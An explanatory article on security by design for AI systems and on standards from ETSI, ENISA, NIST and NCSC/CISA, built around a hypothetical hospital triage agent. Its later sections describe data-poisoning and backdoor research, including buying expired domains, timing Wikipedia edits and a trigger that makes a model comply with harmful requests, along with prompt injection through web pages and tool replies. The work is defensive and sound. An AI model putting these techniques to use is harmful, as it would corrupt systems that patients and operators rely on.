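# Security by design for AI systems and their data networks: what standards require and what they leave open

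## What security by design means for a machine learning system

Security by design means making protection part of a system's architecture and default settings from the first design decisions, and maintaining it through every update until the system is retired. The alternative is to build the system first and add protection once it is in use. Security by design predates modern AI by decades, but machine learning complicates it because part of the system's behaviour comes from data, not from code that a programmer wrote. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, argues that models learn their decision logic from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

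Securing a machine learning system therefore means securing both the computer that runs the model and the data networks, which are the connections that bring data, models or instructions to the system. These networks include the open web, sites that host datasets and models for download, links between organisations, telecom networks, and connections to tools such as a calendar or a database.

A hypothetical hospital wants a triage assistant, a program that asks patients about their symptoms, assesses how urgent each case is and books an appointment. The hospital downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers set during training) for anyone to run. Its staff then tune the model (train it further) on patient records from their own hospital and two neighbouring ones. In use, the assistant looks up medical guidelines on the web and books appointments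 through an outside supplier's system. Because it can make bookings, it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text.

### Three aims and three design principles

US law defines three aims of information security, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces the wording in its *information security* glossary entry. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, so that patients' records reach only the people entitled to see them. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, so that the triage advice comes from the model and guidelines the staff approved. Availability means timely and reliable access, so the assistant has to answer on a busy Monday morning.

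The three aims match the three kinds of violation that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. They also explained that security is hard to prove because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and showing that a system meets it means anticipating every threat. No complete method existed for building a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

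Three of the eight principles apply directly to the hospital's assistant. Under least privilege, every program and every user has only the privileges the job needs. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

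Suppose the hospital adds protection late. To get the assistant working, a technician gives it the receptionists' appointment-system account, which can read, move and cancel any patient's booking. After the first mishap, the supplier adds a filter that looks for forbidden requests. According to Saltzer and Schroeder's analysis, a mistake in a rule that excludes access, such as this filter, tends to let someone through, and nobody may notice in normal use, whereas a mistake in a rule that permits access tends to block a legitimate request, which somebody reports quickly.

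In a version secure by design, the assistant has its own account, which can only reserve a free slot for the patient in the current conversation. The appointment server checks each request itself and does not rely on the model's judgement. If the assistant were deceived, it could still book the wrong slot, but it could not cancel another patient's operation. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard, likewise allows an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and only after a risk assessment.

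Complete mediation is the hardest of the three to apply to a machine learning system. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the patient's words and the text of a web page through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, traces many weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separation. The check on a booking therefore belongs outside the model, in ordinary software that can identify whose session a request came from.

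### How far "AI is software" goes

In October 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), issued an updated guide to security by design and by default, together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from countries including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Lai and Spring, both CISA staff, applied the approach to AI the same year in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argue that AI is a type of software, so its makers, like any software makers, owe customers attention to security from the first idea to the plan for the product's end of life, and a product that is secure out of the box, with little or no configuration and at little or no extra cost.

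Lai and Spring conclude from this that programs that open model files should resist attempts to run untrusted code. They also say that flaws in AI products should receive CVE identifiers, the reference numbers used to track known vulnerabilities, and that software bills of materials, which list a program's components, should cover models and the data they depend on. They argue that problems peculiar to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can get the same result by breaking into the server it runs on.

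That order is right for a hospital with an unpatched server, but it helps less against attacks that need no break-in. An attacker can edit a web page that the assistant reads without touching a hospital computer, and a fully patched server will still deliver the altered page. Lai and Spring accept that some AI-specific problems remain after developers have adopted all the ordinary practices. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and many defences were adopted because they have worked in practice so far. Treating AI as software gives the hospital a useful baseline, but it leaves open how to arrange the parts of the system that learn.

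Guidance on the architecture of secure AI systems was scarce for a long time. In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) reviewed publications from 20 organisations that software engineers commonly consult, including CISA and NIST. Of the 42 promising documents on AI they selected, none contained architectural guidance. They also searched 1,161 academic articles, kept three, and drew 16 guidelines from them. One guideline proposes a switch that lets a person reduce the AI's decisions to suggestions for review, and another proposes a registry of components and training data. Only one of the 16 appeared in more than one of the three articles, so there was little sign yet of settled practice.

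### The pipeline and what feeds it

A machine learning pipeline is the sequence from collecting data through training, packaging and deploying a model to updating and retiring it. Official texts divide this sequence in different ways. NSA uses six stages defined by NIST, from planning to monitoring, and includes secure deletion of data in the last. ETSI uses five phases, one of which is end of life. When the hospital uses a downloaded model, the developer and the hospital each go through the sequence, and the hospital sees only what happens on its own side.

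The developer's first asset is the training data, which comes from the open web and dataset hosts. Training turns this data into weights, and at that stage the training code and the computers that run it also need protection. The developer then packages the weights as a model file and uploads it to a model host. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. By checking the hash, the hospital can confirm that it has the file the developer released, but it can't learn what was in the training data.

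The hospital starts with the design stage, where the assets are decisions about what the assistant may do, which networks it will connect to, and which staff are responsible for it. No data flows yet, and changes cost less than they will at any later stage.

The next stage is collection, where the asset is the set of patient records. Two thirds of the contributing hospitals send theirs over a link that a telecom company operates between organisations. NSA recommends encrypting data in transit, using hashes to detect alteration, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. It also recommends tracking provenance, a checkable record of where data came from and what was done to it, in a signed ledger that allows additions but no unrecorded edits. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has recommended this guidance to health care leaders.

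Tuning produces a new asset, the tuned weights, which may carry traces of the records used for tuning. ETSI requires dedicated environments for development and tuning, and requires non-public training data to stay inside them. Because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, Lai and Spring suggest that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data.

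In testing, the assets are the test cases and the results on which staff base their approval. ETSI requires organisations to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so the hospital cannot rely on the developer's scores alone. The NSA calls for new verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

Deployment adds the system prompt (standing instructions for how the model should behave) and the credentials for the appointment system, which the assistant reaches through a tool connection. Once the assistant is running, the assets also include patients' conversations, the logs, and the guidelines it fetches from the web. Retrieval-augmented generation means placing fetched documents in the model's input so that it can draw on them. This keeps the assistant current without retraining, but it also makes the open web a supplier for as long as the assistant uses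 it.

Updates repeat earlier stages, since a new version of the base model comes from the model host and patients' feedback may become training data. At retirement, ETSI requires the secure deletion of the applicable data and configuration details. A copy of the tuned weights left on an old disk could still reveal information about the patients.

### Attacks and trust boundaries

Researchers sort attacks on such a system by what the attacker does. Data poisoning means changing or adding data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A common variety plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained model, or an update to a model, that others then build on.

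In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output, without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that image classifiers misclassified as speed limit signs. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a model's input, directly or inside a document the model processes, to make the model depart from its intended use.

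A confidentiality attack extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks as "privacy" attacks, the usual term in their field, and note that the usual term in traditional cybersecurity is "confidentiality". Membership inference establishes only whether a particular record was in the training set, but for a model tuned on hospital records, that reveals that someone was a patient. Availability attacks include inputs that force a model to do so much computation that other users have to wait.

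Which of these the hospital has to expect depends on its trust boundaries, the points where data enters its system from a party it does not control.

| What crosses the boundary | Who is on the other side | Main attacks to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Model file and later updates | The developer and the model host | Model poisoning; data poisoning inherited from the developer's training data |
| Patient records for tuning | Two neighbouring hospitals and a telecom operator | Data poisoning; interception of the records |
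| Medical guidelines | Anyone able to edit the web pages | Prompt injection; false medical content |
| Patients' messages | Anyone who opens the assistant | Evasion; prompt injection; confidentiality attacks; overload |
| Replies from the appointment system | The outside supplier | Prompt injection inside a reply; false booking data |

The model file and the patient records cross into the system once for each version, so staff can stop and inspect them. Web pages, messages and booking replies cross within seconds and in any number, so the checks on them have to run unattended. Comparing hashes quickly shows whether a file has changed, but no comparably simple test shows that a large set of records contains no poisoned entries.

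### What a standard is

Some of the texts setting out what the hospital should do are advice, and others have been through a formal vote. ETSI's *Understanding standards* quotes the World Trade Organisation's definition of a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has approved "for repeated or continuous application, with which compliance is not mandatory". Laws and contracts can give a standard more force.

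Six abbreviations recur in this field. ISO/IEC refers to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which jointly publish information technology standards. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes standards for information and communication technology. CEN-CENELEC is a pair of European committees, one of them for electrical engineering. Their members are 43 national bodies in 34 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its guidance on AI attacks is voluntary. ITU-T is the standards arm of the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, is an open community of engineers who write the internet's protocols.

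A guideline is advice, and its issuer can usually publish it without anyone else's vote, as the NSA and its partners did. A technical specification contains requirements but goes through a faster process than a full standard. At ETSI, the committee that drafts a specification also approves it. At CEN and CENELEC, the national members vote, and CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables* reserves specifications for cases such as evolving technologies or competing solutions that do not yet have enough agreement for a European Standard. Conflicting national standards may stay in force alongside a CEN or CENELEC specification. At both ISO and ETSI, technical reports provide information and set no requirements.

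A European Standard has more weight because, once the national bodies approve it, CEN-CENELEC rules require them to adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Some European Standards, called harmonised standards, are also developed at the European Commission's request to support EU law. An international standard, issued by a worldwide organisation such as ISO, has a wider reach, but each country decides whether to adopt it.

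ETSI published its baseline for AI as a technical specification in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure, it became a European Standard in December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

Requirements of the same form can differ in precision. ETSI's documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the baseline uses "shall" both for releasing hashes and for designing AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. An assessor can check the hashes in minutes. But the baseline doesn't specify the strength or number of attacks that a system must withstand, and it refers readers to a companion specification for evaluation methods.

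## 2019 to 2023: the first reviews of what existing standards left out

ETSI (2019) announced a group called Securing Artificial Intelligence on 1 October 2019, five and a half years before it issued its baseline requirements in April 2025. The group's founding members included BT, Huawei, Telefónica and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its remit covered how to defend AI, how attackers could use it and how it could help defenders. ETSI wrote that there was no common understanding of what an attack on AI was, or of how someone would create and spread one.

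So the group first planned a set of definitions, a problem statement, and a study of where training data comes from. The study appeared as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021). The group modelled the problem statement on an earlier ETSI document about virtualised telecom networks, whose functions run as software on ordinary servers. ETSI credited that document with enabling security by design in those networks, and wanted the new statement to rank the threats to AI and recommend actions.

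### What ETSI found at each stage

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) does not rank threats, makes few recommendations and sets no requirements. Alex Leadbeater, the chair of the ETSI group, said in Land Mobile's *AI security group publishes first findings* that the aim was to define the challenges comprehensively. He added that there was plenty of discussion about AI ethics but none about standards for securing AI.

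ETSI divided the machine learning pipeline into eight stages. For each stage, it recorded which of confidentiality, integrity and availability face threats specific to machine learning, and it left out problems common to all hardware and software.

| Stage | Aims at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Integrity | An attacker poisons the data, or careless collection degrades it |
| Data curation | Integrity | Someone tampers with the labels |
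| Model design | Generic issues only | None given |
| Software build | Generic issues only | None given |
| Training | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | An attacker plants a backdoor |
| Testing | Availability | Inputs that the tests did not cover make the system fail in use |
| Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Queries show whether a record was in the training set |
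| Upgrades | Integrity, availability | New parameters carry poison or set off a backdoor |

ETSI called training the most critical stage because it establishes how the system behaves. Attacks during training can also compromise confidentiality. In one of ETSI's examples, the attacker knows neither the training data nor the model's parameters, but can add synthetic examples to the training set. These are designed so that the trained model's outputs for them carry information about the genuine data. ETSI also explained that poisoned training data is hard to find because the datasets are very large and often come from many separate sources.

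The entry for model design is surprising in a field that recommends security by design. The finding is easier to defend given that ETSI used "model design" to mean equations, cost functions and the layers of a neural network. ETSI discussed the architecture of the surrounding system only under deployment, and treated it as a generic matter. As a result, none of the eight stages specifically covers the hospital's most important decision, the choice of account the triage assistant uses to make bookings. ETSI described four types of attack, which were poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering, but not prompt injection.

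In 2020, ETSI wrote that theoretical attacks were plentiful but that practical attacks with enough motivation and impact were less common. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), which replaced that report, describes practical attacks as increasingly common, particularly those that use generative AI or impersonate people. The findings for the eight stages stayed the same.

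### ENISA's review of March 2023

By 2023 the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, a law whose requirements for "high-risk" AI systems included cybersecurity. Companies would need standards to show that they complied. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a study based on documents rather than experiments. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) listed the standards that existed or were in preparation, judged how much of AI security they covered, and made eight recommendations.

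Bezombes and colleagues concentrated on machine learning and on ISO and IEC, CEN-CENELEC, and ETSI, whose work could become harmonised standards. They also found AI projects at almost every other standards organisation, with very little consistency among them. Another survey had counted more than 250 documents. Bezombes and colleagues reported that they could hardly ever see the content of such documents, especially drafts, and so could not judge them beyond their titles. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be covered in documents they could not read.

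The review defines AI cybersecurity in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense is protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components, and of the data and processes around them, throughout the system's life. The broad sense adds qualities that make a system trustworthy: data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability.

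Bezombes and colleagues adopted the narrow sense but kept returning to the broad one, because the two overlap. A nurse who reviews the assistant's urgency ratings protects patients, but she may also be the first to notice that someone has tampered with the model. But at CEN-CENELEC, one committee handled cybersecurity in the narrow sense and another handled AI and trustworthiness. The review warned that the cybersecurity and AI fields could each produce standards for the same quality, such as robustness, and that these standards might conflict.

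### The argument that AI is software

The review's central argument is that AI is essentially software, so whatever applies to software can apply to AI, provided that somebody explains how. Lai and Spring of CISA took much the same position later that year.

Bezombes and colleagues named three general standards as particularly relevant. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 covers the controls it can use. Both are relevant to all three security aims. ISO 9001, on quality management, matters most for integrity and availability, because controlling data quality gives an organisation some protection against poisoning.

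In their analysis, Bezombes and colleagues wrote that general standards can help to mitigate "many of the risks" to AI, but in their conclusion they wrote that these standards mitigate the risks only partially. ENISA's press release, *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a still weaker claim, that what applies to software "could be applicable to AI".

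The draft AI Act also gave the premise some legal support in 2023, because it defined an AI system as software developed with certain techniques. The adopted Act instead refers to a "machine-based system", wording that appears in the definition ETSI cites.

NIST instead emphasized how AI differs from other software. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, acknowledges the many standards for software but describes the risks of AI as "in many ways unique", in a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A whole appendix covers how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. Bezombes and colleagues also listed many exceptions, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The important question is how far ordinary software controls apply to AI.

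Standards on software quality refer to data manipulation but do not mention data poisoning, an example used by Bezombes and colleagues. They proposed guidance explaining that poisoning is a form of data manipulation, so that existing measures can address it "at least to some extent".

If someone intercepts patient records on their way to the hospital and changes urgent cases to non-urgent, the hashes no longer match those the sending hospital supplied, and staff reject the file. Hash checking is a conventional control against data manipulation, and here it stops a poisoning attack without requiring staff to know anything about machine learning.

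Suppose a clerk at the neighbouring hospital, who is authorised to enter records, enters 200 false ones. Each describes a patient with chest pain, includes the same unusual phrase and is labelled "non-urgent". The neighbouring hospital signs the dataset and sends it. The signature is valid, the hashes match, and the access log shows an authorised user doing routine work. If the attack works, the tuned assistant will give low priority to any patient with chest pain whose message contains the phrase.

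Integrity controls compare data with an approved earlier version, which in this case already contains the poisoned records. In a training set, 200 false records can also change the model's output for patients who were never in the data, whereas in an ordinary database they would just be 200 wrong entries.

Quality management offers a second but fairly weak chance to catch the clerk. If the dataset holds 100,000 records and a reviewer reads 500 at random, the reviewer will see one false record on average, and has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. A reviewer who sees one must still recognise it as false. Bezombes and colleagues noted that manual checks on data quality can become impossible at the scale machine learning needs.

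Testing the finished model runs into further trouble, which the ETSI group had described before it published anything else. In a notice to the IETF in December 2019, ETSI (2019) gave four reasons why security testing of AI needs different approaches:

- AI differs from traditional systems in ways that affect both its security and how to test it.
- A system that goes on learning may gradually lose security properties that it once had.
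- Testers do not know all the expected results in advance, so it is harder to decide whether the system has passed.
- Training data shapes the behaviour of learned systems.

The argument from software therefore holds for data tampered with in storage or in transit, but it is much weaker for data that was false when it was entered. ENISA's next publication on the subject, in June 2023, allowed for both cases. It proposed a three-layer framework, with ordinary cybersecurity at the bottom, AI-specific measures above it, and sector-specific measures on top.

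### Nine limits

The review by Bezombes and colleagues described nine things that existing standards lacked or could not yet supply, and it did not present the software argument as complete.

1. Standards bodies had no shared terminology. ISO/IEC, ETSI and NIST had all defined AI in their own documents, and the bodies did not sort attacks in the same way either. ETSI's problem statement treats adversarial samples (inputs that make a model fail) partly as a threat to availability, while ENISA's review puts evasion under integrity. Without common terms, Bezombes and colleagues wrote, "the first risk to cybersecurity would be not understanding each other".

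2. There was too little guidance on applying software standards to AI. A developer worried about poisoning could read a standard on data manipulation without realising that it was relevant. The review suggested either separate guidance or updates to the standards themselves.

3. AI systems can include hardware, infrastructure and organisational processes, which need guidance of their own. Adding a safety component also changes the risks. If a supervising system switches off a self-driving car when conditions look abnormal, an attacker may try to fake those conditions.

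4. Some models are too opaque for the usual practices of software quality assurance. An engineer can find a faulty rule by reading a program, but reading billions of weights will not usually explain a wrong urgency rating.

5. Compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 applies to an organisation and not to a particular system. The hospital could hold certificates under both and still let its assistant use the receptionists' account. European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the proposed law, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. Methods for analysing a single system did exist, including ISO/IEC 15408 for evaluating IT security, but the right measures depend heavily on what the system is for.

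6. Some of the research was not mature enough to standardise. This included work on evasion, on data poisoning, and on measuring robustness, where results were often impossible to compare. Continuous learning, in which a model retrains on data from its own operation, was harder still. Poisoning such a model is easy because nobody can readily check incoming data in real time. High-risk uses would need continuous checks on the data, the model and the risks, and perhaps continuous certification. Bezombes and colleagues considered all this feasible in concept but still a matter for research.

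7. No one could reliably trace data and AI components through their whole life. Data comes from many sources, and developers transform and augment it, often using components that other people made. ISO 9001 helps to trace processes, which is a different thing. The review is not quite consistent on how large this gap was: the analysis calls it largely unaddressed, while the conclusion says that several standards and drafts covered it well and that the failure was in practice.

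8. Metrics and testing procedures did not reflect how machine learning behaves. A learned model always makes some errors, it accepts too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing, and a small change in an input can produce a large change in the output. Users therefore need reliable measures to distinguish an attack from ordinary error.

9. No standard adequately covered the competence of the people and organisations that audit, test and certify AI systems, including their competence in cybersecurity. Under the draft AI Act some systems would need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to carry out assessments. A body without the right skills could make bad assessments and, the review warned, even distort the market.

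The review's two example metrics, precision and recall, show how difficult the problem with metrics is. For the triage assistant, precision is the share of cases marked urgent that really are urgent, and recall is the share of urgent cases that it marks as urgent. Bezombes and colleagues suggested that values outside the usual range may indicate an attack, but noted that this works better against massive attacks than specific ones.

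Suppose 500 urgent patients use the assistant in a month and it normally recognises 475 of them, a recall of 95%. If an attacker caused two more misses, recall would fall to 94.6%, and nobody could tell that month from an ordinary one. The staff would notice 100 more misses, which would lower recall to 75%.

Standards committees could address terminology, guidance and assessors' skills by getting the right people to agree on a text. Agreement was not enough for evasion and continuous learning, because researchers had not finished developing the methods to be standardised. This was a problem for the AI Act, whose draft named data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems should address, where appropriate. Bezombes and colleagues warned that these immature areas might become gaps in the standards supporting the law, depending on how regulators organised conformity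 assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements.

### The guidelines of November 2023

Governments could issue advice faster than committees could issue standards. In late November 2023 the NCSC and CISA released *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, prepared with 21 other agencies and ministries and with companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 23 cybersecurity organisations that endorsed the guidelines (CISA, 2023) came from 18 countries, including every member of the G7, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, had warned in June about the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems in later years.

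Secure design, one of the guidelines' four parts, covers staff awareness, threat modelling and the choice of model. Here the agencies went well beyond ETSI, which covered "generic issues only". They advised developers to consider how a model's architecture and size affect its robustness, to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, and to treat imported models as untrusted code. A hospital following this advice would scan the downloaded model in isolation and limit the assistant's booking rights before connecting the assistant to anything.

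Secure development covers suppliers, records and technical debt (shortcuts that save time now but create more work later). Developers should document where training data came from and track models, prompts and logs as valuable assets. For secure deployment, the agencies recommended protecting the model and its infrastructure, preparing for incidents, and releasing a system only after a security evaluation. Secure operation and maintenance means monitoring inputs and behaviour, treating major updates as new versions, and sharing lessons from incidents.

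NCSC and CISA wrote mainly for providers of AI systems that use a hosted model or reach one through an external interface, but they urged managers, data scientists and risk owners to read their guidance too. They define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The hospital is therefore both a provider to its patients and a user of someone else's model.

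The agencies said that providers of components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users rarely have the visibility or expertise to assess a component's risks. Providers should also warn users of any risks that remain. The guidelines tell organisations to require their suppliers to meet the same security standards that the organisations apply to other software, but a hospital that has downloaded a free model, for example, has little means of requiring this of the model's developer.

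The guidelines narrowed some of the gaps ENISA identified. They closely follow established practice for secure software, including NIST's framework for software development, and so supply part of the missing guidance on applying it to AI. For traceability, they recommend computing and sharing hashes or signatures of models and datasets as soon as training ends.

The guidelines were weaker as a basis for judging anyone's work. In *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, Satter and Bartz of Reuters described the agreement as non-binding and its recommendations as mostly general, and wrote that it did not deal with how developers gather data. The last criticism is a little harsh, since the guidelines call for records of data sources and attention to the integrity of datasets, but they set no rules for collecting the data.

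NCSC described the contents of the guidelines as "suggested behaviours", and the agencies provided the text "as is", without accepting liability for its use. The guidelines call for "appropriate and effective security evaluation" before release, such as benchmarking and red teaming (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses). They do not specify which attacks to try, how many, or what rate of failure should stop a release, so one hospital could test an assistant for an afternoon, another could test the same assistant for three months, and both could claim to have followed the advice.

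The agencies would have struggled to be more exact, because the research needed to justify a pass mark was still unsettled. They also did not say who was competent to check the work. Claire W promised regular reviews of the guidelines and invited feedback in the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*. This is useful for advice in a fast-moving field, but an assessor needs a fixed text with criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18282* is intended to supply objective criteria of this kind, but it only reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft, in May 2026.

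## 2023 to 2026: poisoned training data from the open web

Much of the training data not covered by collection rules in the November 2023 guidelines comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Hundreds of papers had already been written on data poisoning, but most assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption and found two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a real dataset.

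### Datasets that are lists of addresses

An image dataset for training can be too large to store and distribute, and distributing it may also breach privacy or copyright. Maintainers therefore often publish only an index, which lists web addresses with a caption or label for each. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the index and runs a program that fetches whatever is at each address that day.

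The dataset's index of image addresses stays fixed, but a website's owner can change the image at an address at any time. The maintainer may therefore have checked one set of images while the user trains on another. The website can also change owners, because anyone can take over a domain name when its holder stops paying for it. In what Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, an attacker buys lapsed domains that appear in an index and serves altered images from the old addresses.

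A cryptographic hash of each item detects the switch. When the maintainer first collects an image, they compute its hash with a function such as SHA-256 and publish the hash beside the address. The user's download program later hashes the file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Hash checks were rare in 2022. Only two of the ten datasets in the original study came with hashes, and most of the popular programs for downloading those two did not check them.

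Between 0.09% and 6.48% of the data in each dataset was hosted on expired domains, and the oldest datasets generally had the highest shares. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

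To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable worked more than 90% of the time.

They also checked whether people still downloaded these old lists. They bought six lapsed domains per dataset, answered every request with an error message, and logged who sent it. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had done so. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They searched only two datasets, though, and only for attacks made by buying domains.

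### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second way to poison training data is to edit a site that anyone can change. Wikipedia publishes a copy of itself twice a month, and developers train on the copy because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program works through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article to within about an hour on average. They use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to land just before the article is copied.

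"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles as they appear in the snapshots used for training. For other languages, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves. They combined predictions of when each article would be copied into a snapshot with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors undo bad changes. An attacker would probably fall short of these figures in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers, but poisoning attacks need far less.

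Hashes don't help here, because the user receives exactly the copy that Wikipedia published. Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that would make the attacker keep the bad text in place for longer. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, a randomly timed malicious edit would miss the copy about nine times in ten. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that extending the correction window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence helps against an edit so subtle that a human reviewer accepts it.

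### What strict checking costs

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. But three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

One reason for reluctance is that a strict check throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A website that resizes a photograph or saves it in another format changes the hash, just as an attacker would. A developer who enforced the check would keep only a third of the dataset, and so has a motive to switch it off.

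Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the data, but a capable attacker can still adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

### A count instead of a percentage

Earlier studies of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are safer because 0.1% of their huge datasets is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from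 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

The standard amount of text was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with double the standard amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

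Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down.

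The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was not visibly better protected.

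In another experiment, closer to how the hospital tunes its triage assistant, Souly and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. If the same holds for medical records, the dishonest clerk's 200 false records would be about as dangerous among 100,000 genuine ones as among 10,000.

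Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies of this are inconclusive. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that switched the model's language to German. They tested no pretrained model above 13 billion parameters and no complicated behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in particular circumstances. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or get around safety training than ones that produce gibberish.

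Anthropic also argues that the result is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This argument is fair for a developer who keeps its sources private and filters them carefully, but it is less reassuring for public datasets, since Carlini and colleagues had shown that an outsider could pay $60 to get content into them.

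### What a filter achieves

Developers filter web text before training on it, and simple arithmetic shows how much this helps. Let N be the number of poisoned documents that must survive for the attack to work, and r the fraction that the filter removes. If the attacker places M documents, then M × (1 − r) survive on average, so the attacker has to place

M = N / (1 − r).

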